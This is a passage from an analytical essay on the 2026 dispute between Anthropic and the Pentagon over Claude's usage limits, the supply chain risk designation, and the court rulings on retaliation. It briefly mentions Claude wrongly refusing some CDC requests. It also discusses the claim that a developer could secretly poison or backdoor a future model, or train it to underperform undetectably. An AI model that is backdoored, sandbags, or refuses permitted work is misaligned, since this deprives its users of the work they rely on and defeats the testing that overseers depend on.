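But Anthropic was also campaigning for laws and keeping more distance from Trump than its competitors did. In the fall of 2025 it supported a California law requiring transparency from AI developers. Its co-founder Jack Clark described a strategy of making AI systems more transparent, then using the findings to argue for further policies. The company also published a detailed report on a cyber espionage campaign that had used Claude. Critics treated all three as parts of one agenda. Leicht thought this suspicion was exaggerated, since people who believe something is dangerous will expect more information to support their case, but he still thought it would do damage. If skeptics discount a company's findings because it wants regulation, the company has an incentive to compensate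 by publishing more alarming findings, which gives skeptics more reason for suspicion.

Leicht advised cutting back on political positioning and concentrating on providing trustworthy information. He warned that if Anthropic gave money to Public First, opponents could portray the company as funding people who want to slow AI down. Anthropic later funded the group's advocacy arm. Leicht also expected a change of course to take years to show results, because in the short term "no one believes you anyways." So even if he is right, Anthropic might have fared no better in February 2026 if it had followed his advice in late 2025.

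### What a company can do before a dispute

Officials expect a supplier to say whatever helps it make a sale, but a refusal that loses the sale is harder to explain as salesmanship. Such a refusal is a costly signal, an act that people believe because someone insincere would be unlikely to accept the loss it brings. Amodei knew what the Pentagon had threatened to do when he rejected its terms, and his company had already given up revenue from Chinese firms.

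Making a sacrifice shows that a company means what it says, but people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. How much the sacrifice should sway an official depends partly on how often the company raises false alarms. A sacrifice also does not show whether the motive is safety or ideology. In his February 27 post, Hegseth called Anthropic's refusal "corporate virtue-signaling," so he took the sacrifice as a political display. The surge of new customers that followed could only have encouraged this reading, although Anthropic can hardly have counted on it.

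A company can also avoid partisan framing. Max Winga, who works on public messaging at the campaign group ControlAI, made the case for this in *You’re an AI Expert—Not an Influencer* (Winga, 2026). He argues that audiences value influencers for who they are and experts for what they know, so an expert who comments on unrelated political fights loses credibility and gains nothing. Opponents can then quote the unrelated opinion instead of answering the warning about AI. A similar essay, *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, distinguishes the politics that AI safety requires, such as regulation and treaties, from "hobby politics," which is everything else. It compares a safety advocate who posts about housing policy to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth and then tweets about zoning, leaving people to wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid.

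Most of Anthropic's political activity was of the necessary kind, because it concerned export controls, state AI laws and transparency, all of which affect the company's stated purpose. In October 2025 Amodei wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics," according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). In the same statement he quoted the vice president's remarks on AI with approval and offered to work with people "of any political stripe." But he had also called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* recounts from *The Wall Street Journal*. The two essays warn against remarks like that, which a president who takes insults personally could remember for a long time.

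Winga's essay appeared about an hour after Hegseth's post, which attacked Anthropic for the rhetoric of "effective altruism," a movement with close ties to AI safety. One reader said events had already made the essay's advice look wrong. Winga answered that the Pentagon could attack Anthropic as woke precisely because experts had strayed into partisan politics. Another reader doubted that silence about politics helps, because audiences are good at guessing an expert's politics and resent attempts to hide them.

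Winga's answer works better for the warlord remark than for the objection itself. A company can avoid gratuitous insults, but Anthropic could not have opposed mass surveillance without discussing government power, however careful its language. A company also has much less control over what its opponents call it than over what it says. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes a similar problem with climate change. Campaigners appealed to everyone's interest in a livable planet, but industries that stood to lose money spent decades portraying the cause as left-wing, and many of the proposed solutions did resemble policies the left already wanted.

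Stating limits in advance should reduce the suspicion that a company invented them for the occasion. Anthropic did this in June 2024, when Biden was president. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced usage policy exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The ban on using Claude to design or use weapons stayed in place. By September 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* also listed domestic surveillance among the uses still prohibited for government customers.

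The company loosened other limits as its models improved. Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion* (October 2025) reported that Anthropic intended to let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude for cyber operations with a human in the loop. Previously, they had used it only for tasks like analyzing threats. Claude would also make recommendations about foreign intelligence, help with war games and training materials, and be available for testing possible future uses. Axios' source said that greater capability and reliability had made this possible. The pattern suggests that Anthropic was adjusting its limits to the evidence, since a company opposed to military work on principle would not have kept expanding that work.

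Two senior officials, however, worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons, according to *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti reported in September that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. Its policy restricted how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude, because these agencies conduct surveillance. The officials also complained that the policy was vague because it did not define "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement. OpenAI's policy, by comparison, prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals," which implied that authorized monitoring was acceptable.

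Publishing a limit early is only a partial defense. It shows that the company did not make up the rule during the dispute, but if the rule is vague, officials may suspect that politics guides how the company interprets it. Anthropic would have had a better answer if it had defined the term and kept a list of refused requests that officials could inspect. The list could have shown whether it had treated similar requests the same way under Biden. These steps would not have addressed the complaint of one official in Albergotti's report, who objected to the limit itself as a moral judgment on how law enforcement does its job.

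Sharing evidence early and privately also lets officials study a problem, ask awkward questions and change their minds without seeming to give in to a company. According to TechRepublic, Amodei recommended in March 2025 that AI companies and the government set up classified channels for discussing risks. Anthropic had already given the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the institute shared its test results with its American counterpart. During the Pentagon talks, Amodei explained the limits by email, and the company later briefed officials about its Mythos model before giving anyone outside access to it.

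When a company objects privately, outsiders cannot check what it said or when. A member of Congress who first hears about the dispute in the newspapers may assume that the company's concern is new. If officials ignore a private warning, the company has to drop the matter or go public, and it may lose the goodwill it earned by being discreet if it goes public.

### Anthropic's record with the government

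A developer can also earn trust through a history of reliable work, and Anthropic had an unusually good one. Anthropic says it has supported the US military since June 2024 and was the first developer of frontier models to put them on the government's classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described much of what followed. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets the Pentagon's contractors, examined the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration approved Claude at the highest cloud security levels for sensitive but unclassified work.

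The agreement, worth up to $200 million, came in July and was to last two years. In announcing it, Anthropic claimed that its safety testing and "strict usage policies" made Claude especially suitable for sensitive national security work. The customer later punished the company for those restrictions. In August, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government.

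Apart from the argument over usage limits, Anthropic said it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers, and the government did not contest this. Government lawyers kept raising one incident from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

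The red lines were in force throughout, and the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026. This is good evidence that officials had tolerated the limits, but weaker evidence that they respected the reasons for them. Officials can trust a firm with secrets and like its software without caring what it thinks about autonomous weapons.

### Why the record did not prevent the designation

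If a good record protects an objector, Anthropic should have been about as well protected as any company could be. It was not, and people who favor trust-building have to explain why.

Anthropic may have earned the trust of the wrong people. Three weeks after the president's order, Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that many Pentagon staff and contractors were reluctant to give up Claude. An IT contractor said that career technology staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI." Some employees were deliberately slow to replace the model. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the six-month deadline. Others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this." Some had gone back to searching large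 datasets by hand in Excel.

The people who told Reuters that Claude worked better than its rivals had little say in the decision, which the president and his appointees made. They were also loyal to the tool itself. They said replacing it would be slow and expensive, but the story does not quote any of them agreeing that it was unfit for autonomous weapons. Claude's good performance may even have made its limits more irritating to senior officials. According to Albergotti, it was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work, so a contractor that ran into one of Anthropic's restrictions could not easily switch to another supplier. Albergotti thought the models' performance was protecting the company, but warned that its politics could eventually hurt its government business.

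Another explanation is that Anthropic had the trust of senior officials and lost it by criticizing them in public. The timing gives this some support. The California court found no discussion in the record of Anthropic as untrustworthy, or as a supply chain risk, from before the talks became public. But the two officials who spoke to Albergotti were already suspicious in September 2025, months before Amodei's essay and interview. They were angry about the limits and how the company applied them, so publicity may have worsened the hostility but did not create it.

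Independence and trust can also conflict. Independence helps only if it is visible, and a company makes it very visible by refusing the government in public, but the officials it refuses may see the publicity as a breach of trust. The best compromise is probably to publish general limits early and argue about particular contracts in private. Anthropic mostly did this until January 2026, when Amodei began making the case publicly during the talks. We can't tell whether silence would have helped the company, because Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" wording would have forced it to choose between the contract and its limits either way.

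It may also be unrealistic to expect a good record to prevent punishment. A good record gives officials a reason to believe a company, but Hegseth may well have believed this one and overruled it anyway. We also don't know how the government would have treated a supplier with a poor record that refused the same clause. That supplier might have lost its access immediately, without months of emails and draft contracts.

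### Testing as a substitute for trust

Officials can check some objections without trusting the company. Suppose a developer says its model is too unreliable to select targets. An outside tester could give the model several hundred realistic scenes, some with civilians present, and count its mistakes. Trained soldiers could judge the same scenes for comparison. If the model does badly, the warning is sound even if the developer's executives despise the president. If it does well, officials shouldn't keep the restriction just because the executives have been honest in the past. Testing would also make it easier to treat companies fairly, because officials would judge every company's objection by the same kind of evidence.

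The Pentagon already had evaluations it could have adapted to check Amodei's claim about autonomous weapons. According to the California court, the department and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They used prompts that imitated real tasks and compared the answers with human responses and other baselines. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations.

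In *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Rinehart considers this a missed opportunity. He thinks the Pentagon was right that the state, rather than a supplier, should determine lawful military use, but he criticizes it for seeking broader rights over the technology while learning less about it. Its leaders, he says, accused Anthropic of being woke, then dropped testing requirements that could have revealed such a bias in the model. They also passed up joint research and evaluation, which would have built up the department's own expertise. Hegseth's January memorandum had allowed 180 days to put the new wording into contracts, but the designation came after 53.

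A Pentagon evaluator who finds a model unfit for a weapon the secretary wants may face the same career worries as the staff who stopped using Claude. A tester chosen and paid by the developer may instead feel pressure to support the developer's objection. The UK institute's testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better example because the institute is a public body outside the company and shared its results with another government. For a dispute like this one, the tester would also need access to realistic military scenarios, which are often secret, and enough independence from the department to report an unwelcome result.

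Even an excellent test would not resolve all of the disagreement. It can show how often a weapon would hit the wrong person, but not how many such mistakes are acceptable or who should decide. It is also better at assessing the current model than at predicting how the supplier might change the next one. The Pentagon could repeat the test for each new version, but a skilled supplier might hide a change that the test was not designed to find.

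Testing is least useful for the objection to surveillance. Anthropic said it opposed mass surveillance of Americans because it considered this "a violation of fundamental rights." An evaluator could check the company's narrower worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But no experiment can show whether the government should build detailed profiles of its citizens when the law allows it. When a refusal is moral, officials can check only whether the company applies it consistently, for instance by comparing the requests it refused under one president with those it accepted under another.

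## The government's view that conduct, not politics, cost the company its trust

The administration holds that when testing cannot settle an objection, Congress and the president decide, because voters can replace them, and that a supplier decides only whether to sell. On this account, Anthropic lost the department's trust because it wanted a continuing say in how the military used its product, and officials could have reached that judgment without considering which politicians its executives supported.

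### Who may limit a lawful use

Perhaps the most careful version of the argument comes from outside the government. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought it could not expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." He argued that such a supplier creates a risk even if it does not intend to sabotage anything.

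People who like Anthropic's red lines might dislike another company's. If the only company with a good enough model for missile defense had an owner who opposed defending Taiwan and barred that use in the contract, most people would want an elected government to be able to overrule him, however sincere he was. Anthropic's limit on surveillance is open to the same objection. Congress has, perhaps unwisely, left some purchases of Americans' data legal, and Anthropic wanted to forbid the government from doing something the law allows.

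Vague limits make this worse. An officer using a partly autonomous air defense system might have to judge whether one more automatic step makes it "fully" autonomous, knowing that the supplier may judge differently. Anthropic had no technical means of intervening during a battle, but it could have alleged a breach of contract afterwards or declined to supply the next model.

How much that matters depends on how easily the department can change suppliers. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), which features Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, reported that defense leaders had realized how indispensable Anthropic was and had seen the risk of losing access. A senior Pentagon official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) likewise complained of a vendor restricting "the lawful use of a critical capability." A sole supplier's scruples would in practice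 become military policy, whereas the department could ignore one company's scruples if it had five interchangeable suppliers.

The argument that elected leaders should decide does not depend on Anthropic's politics. It is a good argument for refusing the company's terms, but a weaker one for what the government did next. It implies that the department needs a supplier that accepts those leaders' decisions, and the department can end the contract and look for one. Amodei had already agreed that the military makes military decisions and had offered to help with the handover. To justify calling Anthropic a danger to its systems, the department also needed a reason to think the company might misuse its position as a supplier.

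### The January memorandum

Hegseth had set the general rule seven weeks before Anthropic's deadline, in the Department of War's January 9 AI strategy (2026). Most of the six-page memorandum is about speed. It orders the military to become an "AI-first" force and sets up seven showcase projects, including one on AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution."

The rule on usage limits appears under a heading that puts "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism." Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," so he ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" wording.

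The government's best evidence that its demand was not aimed at Anthropic's politics is that the rule names no company. A vendor that had given millions to the president would have faced the same clause. But the department had been asking Anthropic to drop its restrictions since the fall, so Hegseth may have turned a dispute with one supplier into a general policy. The paragraph containing the rule also rejects diversity programs, "social ideology" and models with ideological "tuning." Hegseth treated vendors' usage limits as part of the same problem before anyone had examined the reasons for a particular limit. He thereby grouped Anthropic's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons with diversity programs, though the two had nothing to do with each other.

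He had also given general guidance on how to weigh such claims: "The risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend. An official following this guidance could believe everything Anthropic said about Claude's mistakes and still reject the limit.

Two other instructions affect the later argument about trust. Hegseth wanted vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of public release, which would make the department depend heavily on whatever each vendor had done in its latest training. He also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to faster adoption, and created a monthly board that could waive requirements not set by statute. A department worried that a supplier might tamper with its next model would normally want more time for testing.

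The memorandum does not specify what should happen to a vendor that refuses the clause, but it instructs program managers to build systems whose AI components the department can replace quickly, without needing the main contractor's support. That would have been a sensible precaution against depending on any supplier, whether it was difficult or merely expensive or slow.

### Michael's case against Anthropic

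In his four-page memorandum of March 2, Michael had to explain why Anthropic was a threat and not just a supplier with unacceptable terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes much of it. Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the talks from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an "unacceptable national security threat." In his account, it rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose further when the company claimed a role in approving operations, dealt with the department through the press and questioned a military use of its technology.

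Michael's technical argument starts from the fact that a large AI model is a black box. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can reliably predict from those numbers what it will do in every situation. Michael wrote that such models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation." He warned that if Anthropic felt the military had crossed its red lines, the company might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. He also warned of "drift," in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In his view, the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party," possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways in).

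The most alarming part of the government's argument did not hold up in the litigation. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but his March 24 declaration discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern." Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that an installed model does not change by itself. The government offered nothing to contradict this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

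Their remaining concern, that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, is a better argument. Anthropic trains a complete replacement for Claude rather than patching it like ordinary software. It could in principle train one to perform badly at tasks it disapproves of, and tests might miss this. Two of the three appeals judges seemed to share the worry at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Katsas said the model might not work in the ways the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box."

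But OpenAI, Google and xAI also train black-box models, and any of them could poison one. The department also decides when to install a new version, so it could have kept the Claude it had tested while it looked for a replacement. Michael said the department was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or accidental intrusions, and the California court noted that the government did not claim to have found any. The technical argument is therefore a reason to be careful with every AI supplier, and to single out Anthropic, the department had to show that it was more likely than the others to do harm.

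Anthropic's refusal to sign might be a reason to distrust it, since a company that cares enough to lose a contract might also care enough to cheat. Government lawyers made a similar argument, saying the company could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into Claude whatever the contract said. If so, signing the clause would not have made Claude any safer. Yet on February 24 Hegseth had offered to drop the threat of designation if Anthropic signed. The offer makes sense if he wanted the contract term, but it is hard to see why he would make it to a company he suspected of sabotage.

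The military also kept using Claude. Gizmodo recounts a CNBC interview in which Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Michael why, if the risk was real, the Pentagon had not removed the model immediately. Claude was in use in the conflict with Iran at the time. Michael denied that the designation was punitive and said removal would take time. That answer is reasonable if the danger lies in future versions, because the installed one would stay as it was, but it responds poorly to the danger described in his own memorandum, that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war.

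### The approval role and the question about an operation

Michael wrote that during the talks Anthropic had claimed "an approval role" in the military's operational decisions. If true, this would be the strongest reason in the memorandum, because no military could let a software company approve its operations. He gave no basis for the claim at the time, but in his March 24 declaration he said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get permission for an exception to a red line.

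So the supposed approval role was an offer to make the limits more flexible. The department could have avoided the phone call by treating each red line as an absolute ban. Still, Michael had a point about how the arrangement would work in practice. If an attack is under way and the only effective response crosses a red line, an officer who has to phone the company is waiting for its approval, even if it means to help. With an absolute ban, commanders at least know in advance what they can't rely on.

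Anthropic denied wanting any such role. Amodei wrote on March 5 that the company had never believed it should take part in operational decisions, and that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas." Both sides could be sincere. Anthropic may have thought it was offering a way out of a rare emergency, while Michael heard a demand for control. But the department kept negotiating for three months after the meeting, and the California court found no record of a supply chain concern from that period. If the remark had shown that Anthropic wanted a place in the chain of command, someone would presumably have recorded that concern before March.

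The last reason in the memorandum is that Anthropic's leadership questioned the use of its technology "during a time of active military operations." Michael later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made the comment to one of the department's software suppliers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the supplier as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the comment raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

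The record does not show what the executive wanted to know. The executive may have been asking whether the raid was legal or moral, or simply whether Claude was good enough for the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

An official who hears secondhand that a supplier is asking about a secret raid has reason to find out why. The department got an answer but still used the company's question against it. Other suppliers could easily conclude that they should not ask. That would be bad for safety, because a developer that knows how the military used its model may be able to point out a weakness the operators missed.

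### Criticism as a reason for distrust

Michael also complained in the memorandum that Anthropic had exploited the department's "good faith negotiations" for its own public relations, had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press," and had "opted to publicly spat" with the department.

The concern about negotiation is reasonable, because people make fewer private offers when they expect them to be published, and a customer may well prefer a discreet supplier. But the complaint is less fair because both sides spoke publicly. The same news coverage quoted Hegseth, and Amodei had complained to Michael about public statements from senior officials.

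Public criticism is much weaker evidence that a supplier plans sabotage. A supplier that planned to corrupt its model would do better to sign whatever it was given and keep quiet, since open hostility invites closer inspection. The strong feelings in Anthropic's public statements might count as evidence of a motive. But a rival that held the same views privately would have the same motive, and officials would not know to look for it. If they treat criticism as a warning sign, they will mostly identify companies that were honest about disagreeing.

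The government argued in court that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying anything in public. This is the right argument for the government because it rests the case on the refusal alone. But it is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, in which the publicity is one of the things that turned a manageable disagreement into a threat, or with the view of Thayer, who supported the government but took for granted that a company may criticize it.

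When the government cites Anthropic's talking to the press as a reason for distrust, the distinction between conduct and politics mostly disappears. Talking to the press is conduct, and an administration can dislike it whichever party the company prefers. But Anthropic was telling the press its safety objection. If stating an objection publicly makes a company less trustworthy, a developer damages its credibility by warning anyone except the officials it disagrees with.

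### The charge of regulatory capture

Some of the administration's distrust of Anthropic is older than the contract dispute. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about why AI should frighten people. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. He later made the same accusation about Amodei's November 2026 proposal for federal legislation.

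Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A large AI developer can afford the lawyers, safety tests and government reports that rules require, while the same requirements might put a small competitor out of business. On this view, a developer that scares officials into adopting such rules gets a protected market, and its warnings are a kind of lobbying. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in November 2025 about Anthropic's report on cyber espionage, which he thought was meant to get openly released models regulated out of existence. Meta published such models, so it had an interest too.

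The charge does not depend on party. Critics said much the same of OpenAI in 2023, when Sam Altman asked Congress to license the most powerful models. The incentive it describes is real even for a sincere company, because people can easily come to believe in rules that would benefit them.

Officials can check how far Sacks's charge applies to a proposed rule by asking which companies it would burden. California's transparency law, which Anthropic supported in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That group includes Anthropic and excludes nearly all startups, so the law fits the charge poorly. Export controls on chips fit it better because they hold back Chinese competitors, although Anthropic gave up its own revenue from China.

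The suspicion of regulatory capture hardly fits the two red lines, which were terms in Anthropic's own contract and put no burden on any other company. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its place there, so if the refusal was meant to hurt competitors, it failed within hours. The suspicion is a good reason to read Anthropic's legislative proposals skeptically, but a weak reason to doubt the company when it admits that its own product is too unreliable for a job the customer wants to pay for.

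### Accepting the principle and rejecting the designation

Many people who think the government should decide how the military fights also think it went too far in this case. Rinehart, the American Enterprise Institute analyst, accepted the principle but criticized how the Pentagon applied it. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation "political theater" and predicted that it would not hold up. Their prediction has been half right so far.

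Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, and only Thayer's supported the government. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who was right, but some of the signatories are unlikely opponents of military authority. One group consisted of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Trade associations for government contractors, whose members depend on the Pentagon's goodwill, told the California court that those members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process."

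Michael seems to have wanted something narrower than what Hegseth announced, which was a ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. On a podcast a week after the announcement, Michael objected to Lockheed Martin designing weapons with Claude but was relaxed about Boeing using it for commercial jets, saying "Have at it," as quoted by Semafor. Government lawyers later conceded that the ban had no legal basis.

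That suggests the department should have responded in proportion to its worry. It could have kept Claude out of weapons work, refused new versions until it had tested them, and let the contract end. Michael's memorandum discusses none of these options. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could prefer what it called "a clean break." The government's best defense of that choice is that sorting through every contractor's uses of Claude would have been slow and uncertain, but Michael easily distinguished weapons from airliners.

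## What the courts found about the motive for the punishment

If the government punished Anthropic for its refusal alone, any company that refuses the same clause should expect the same treatment. But if the government punished it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon, a company might be able to refuse quietly and lose only the contract.

Three federal judges have ruled on the motive. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Two judges of the D.C. Circuit, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found that the government had acted because of the refusal. The two courts reviewed different measures under different statutes, but they considered much the same history.

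### The retaliation test

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for what they say, though it does not entitle anyone to a government contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California requires a company alleging retaliation to prove that it engaged in protected speech and that the government did something that would "chill a person of ordinary firmness," meaning discourage an ordinarily determined person from continuing to speak. The company must also prove that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, though not necessarily the only one.

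If the company proves all this, the government has to show that it would have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate, not just that it could have. Suppose inspectors find rats in a restaurant, and the city closes it the day after the owner insults the mayor. If the city immediately closes every restaurant with rats, the closure is legal, even if the mayor was pleased by it. If the city normally gives owners a week to clean up, it could have closed this restaurant but hasn't shown that it would have done so without the insult.

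The government argued that Anthropic's case failed at the start because the company had only been bargaining over a contract, so "no speech or expressive conduct" was involved. Lin disagreed, citing *Janus*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision that recognized that contract talks between a government and a union can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic had told officials and the public why it thought certain uses of AI were dangerous, and she considered this protected speech even though a contract was also at stake.

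Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the court that the government's measures would inhibit professional debate about the technology's risks. The government did not dispute that the measures would discourage speech, so the main question left was its motive.

### The evidence that criticism was a motive

Lin first ruled on March 26, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. She issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure while a case continues, and called Hegseth's actions "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation," as Law & Crime reported. On August 27, she granted summary judgment, which a judge can do without a trial only if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. By then, the government had produced its official record of the decision, which Lin called "slim."

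Lin began with the two posts that announced the punishment. The president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs." Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology," and wrote that the company's position was incompatible with American principles. Both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private emails had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

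That reading of "strong-arm" is not very convincing, because Trump goes on in the same sentence to complain about the contract, saying Anthropic wanted to make the department obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution." Lin had better evidence in the remarks about rhetoric and ideology, since a customer who simply can't accept a supplier's terms has no need to mention either.

Lin also treated it as evidence of motive that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement of February 26. But that statement was also Anthropic's final refusal, and the deadline for accepting the clause was the next day, so officials who cared only about the clause would have acted on the same date. The government's earlier conduct is more informative. It had praised Claude for two years under the same restrictions, and its record contains no doubts about Anthropic from before the dispute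 became public.

Lin also considered that Hegseth had announced the decision on social media before his department began the formal process the statute requires. She thought this made little sense unless he wanted to make a public example of the company. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, saw a wider problem in officials using social media to attack businesses while making flimsy claims about national security. If the department had really feared sabotage, it would have had good reason to secure its systems before alerting the company.

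The best evidence of motive was the government's own risk memorandum, in which Emil Michael listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons for distrusting the company. The memorandum was the department's formal explanation of why Anthropic was dangerous, which made it stronger evidence than posts, since these can exaggerate and a politician may write them mainly to please supporters. Lin called the passages about the company's public statements direct evidence of motive.

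### Whether silence would have helped

Once Lin had found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway. Its lawyers said the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. They pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the department had kept negotiating after Amodei began making his case in public. They argued that the talks would have ended sooner if criticism had been the problem.

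Lin rejected the argument that Anthropic was punished for refusing to sign the contract. One of her several reasons was the government's own claim that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the punishment. If so, the refusal to sign cannot explain it.

Hegseth's offer on February 24 to drop the threat if Anthropic signed counts against that inference. A contradiction in the government's legal argument also does not show what he would have done if Anthropic had refused in silence.

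The long history of cooperation is better evidence. Government lawyers looked for signs that the department had lost trust in Anthropic during the private talks and found one email in which Michael mentioned "trust." Lin found that Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the department.

Lin also answered the argument about continued negotiations. In her view, Michael and Amodei were exchanging contract drafts and seemed to be getting closer to agreement while Hegseth was threatening the company and then publicly punishing it. Michael's "very close here" email came the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Lin thought the government might well have made a quiet deal with the company after publicly punishing it.

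The email seriously undermines the claim that officials feared sabotage. Two days earlier, Michael had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, and nothing had happened in the meantime to make its models safer. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted the company, and its evidence for this was largely things the company had said.

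But evidence that the security explanation was false does not by itself show that criticism was the real reason. Hegseth may have used the designation as leverage to get the clause he wanted, in which case Michael's email was the next step in the bargaining. The government could hardly use this as a defense, because the statute permits a designation only to reduce a supply chain risk. Since the government had the burden of proof at this stage, Lin did not have to rule out an explanation it never offered. Leverage remains a serious possibility for anyone asking what happened rather than who should win the case.

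### The government as a customer

A government has more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer than when it governs the public. It can dismiss a spokesperson who keeps attacking the policies she is paid to explain, though it could not fine a private citizen for the same remarks. Under the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Pickering*, courts weigh an employee's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest in operating efficiently. The Court extended this approach to independent contractors in *Umbehr* in 1996.

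Anthropic was a contractor, so the government wanted Lin to use the more lenient *Pickering* test. She declined because the measures went far beyond what a customer can do. A customer can end a contract or refuse to sign a new one, but the government had barred Anthropic from every federal agency and told private companies to stop dealing with it in business unrelated to the military. Lin considered this an exercise of the state's power over the public, and the government's lawyer conceded that such measures fall outside *Pickering*. She added that a public example is meant to influence other people, presumably AI companies and defense contractors.

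She then applied the lenient test anyway and reached the same result. She found that the government's interest in national security was legitimate, but that the risk of Anthropic secretly corrupting a model was hypothetical and the ban covered agencies with no role in national security. Officials had also undermined their argument by threatening to declare Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act and, later, by discussing work with it on a new model.

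The government had won a similar case earlier in 2026, when a federal employees' union challenged an executive order as retaliation. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, found that the government would have issued the order anyway. Lin distinguished that case partly because the hostile remarks there appeared in talking points that accompanied the order, whereas the president and Hegseth had put theirs in the orders themselves. The distinction is sensible as a matter of evidence, but it means that a more disciplined administration could punish a critic for the same reasons and be much harder to beat in court if it kept hostile remarks out of its official documents.

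Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) covered the July 30 hearing live. When the discussion turned to whether the government could end a contract solely to "stop public criticism of the President," its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin quoted the exchange in her ruling to warn where the argument from lost trust could lead. Criticism nearly always gives the person criticized some reason for distrust, so an official who can punish a supplier for losing his trust can usually punish it for criticizing him.

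### Due process and the order of events

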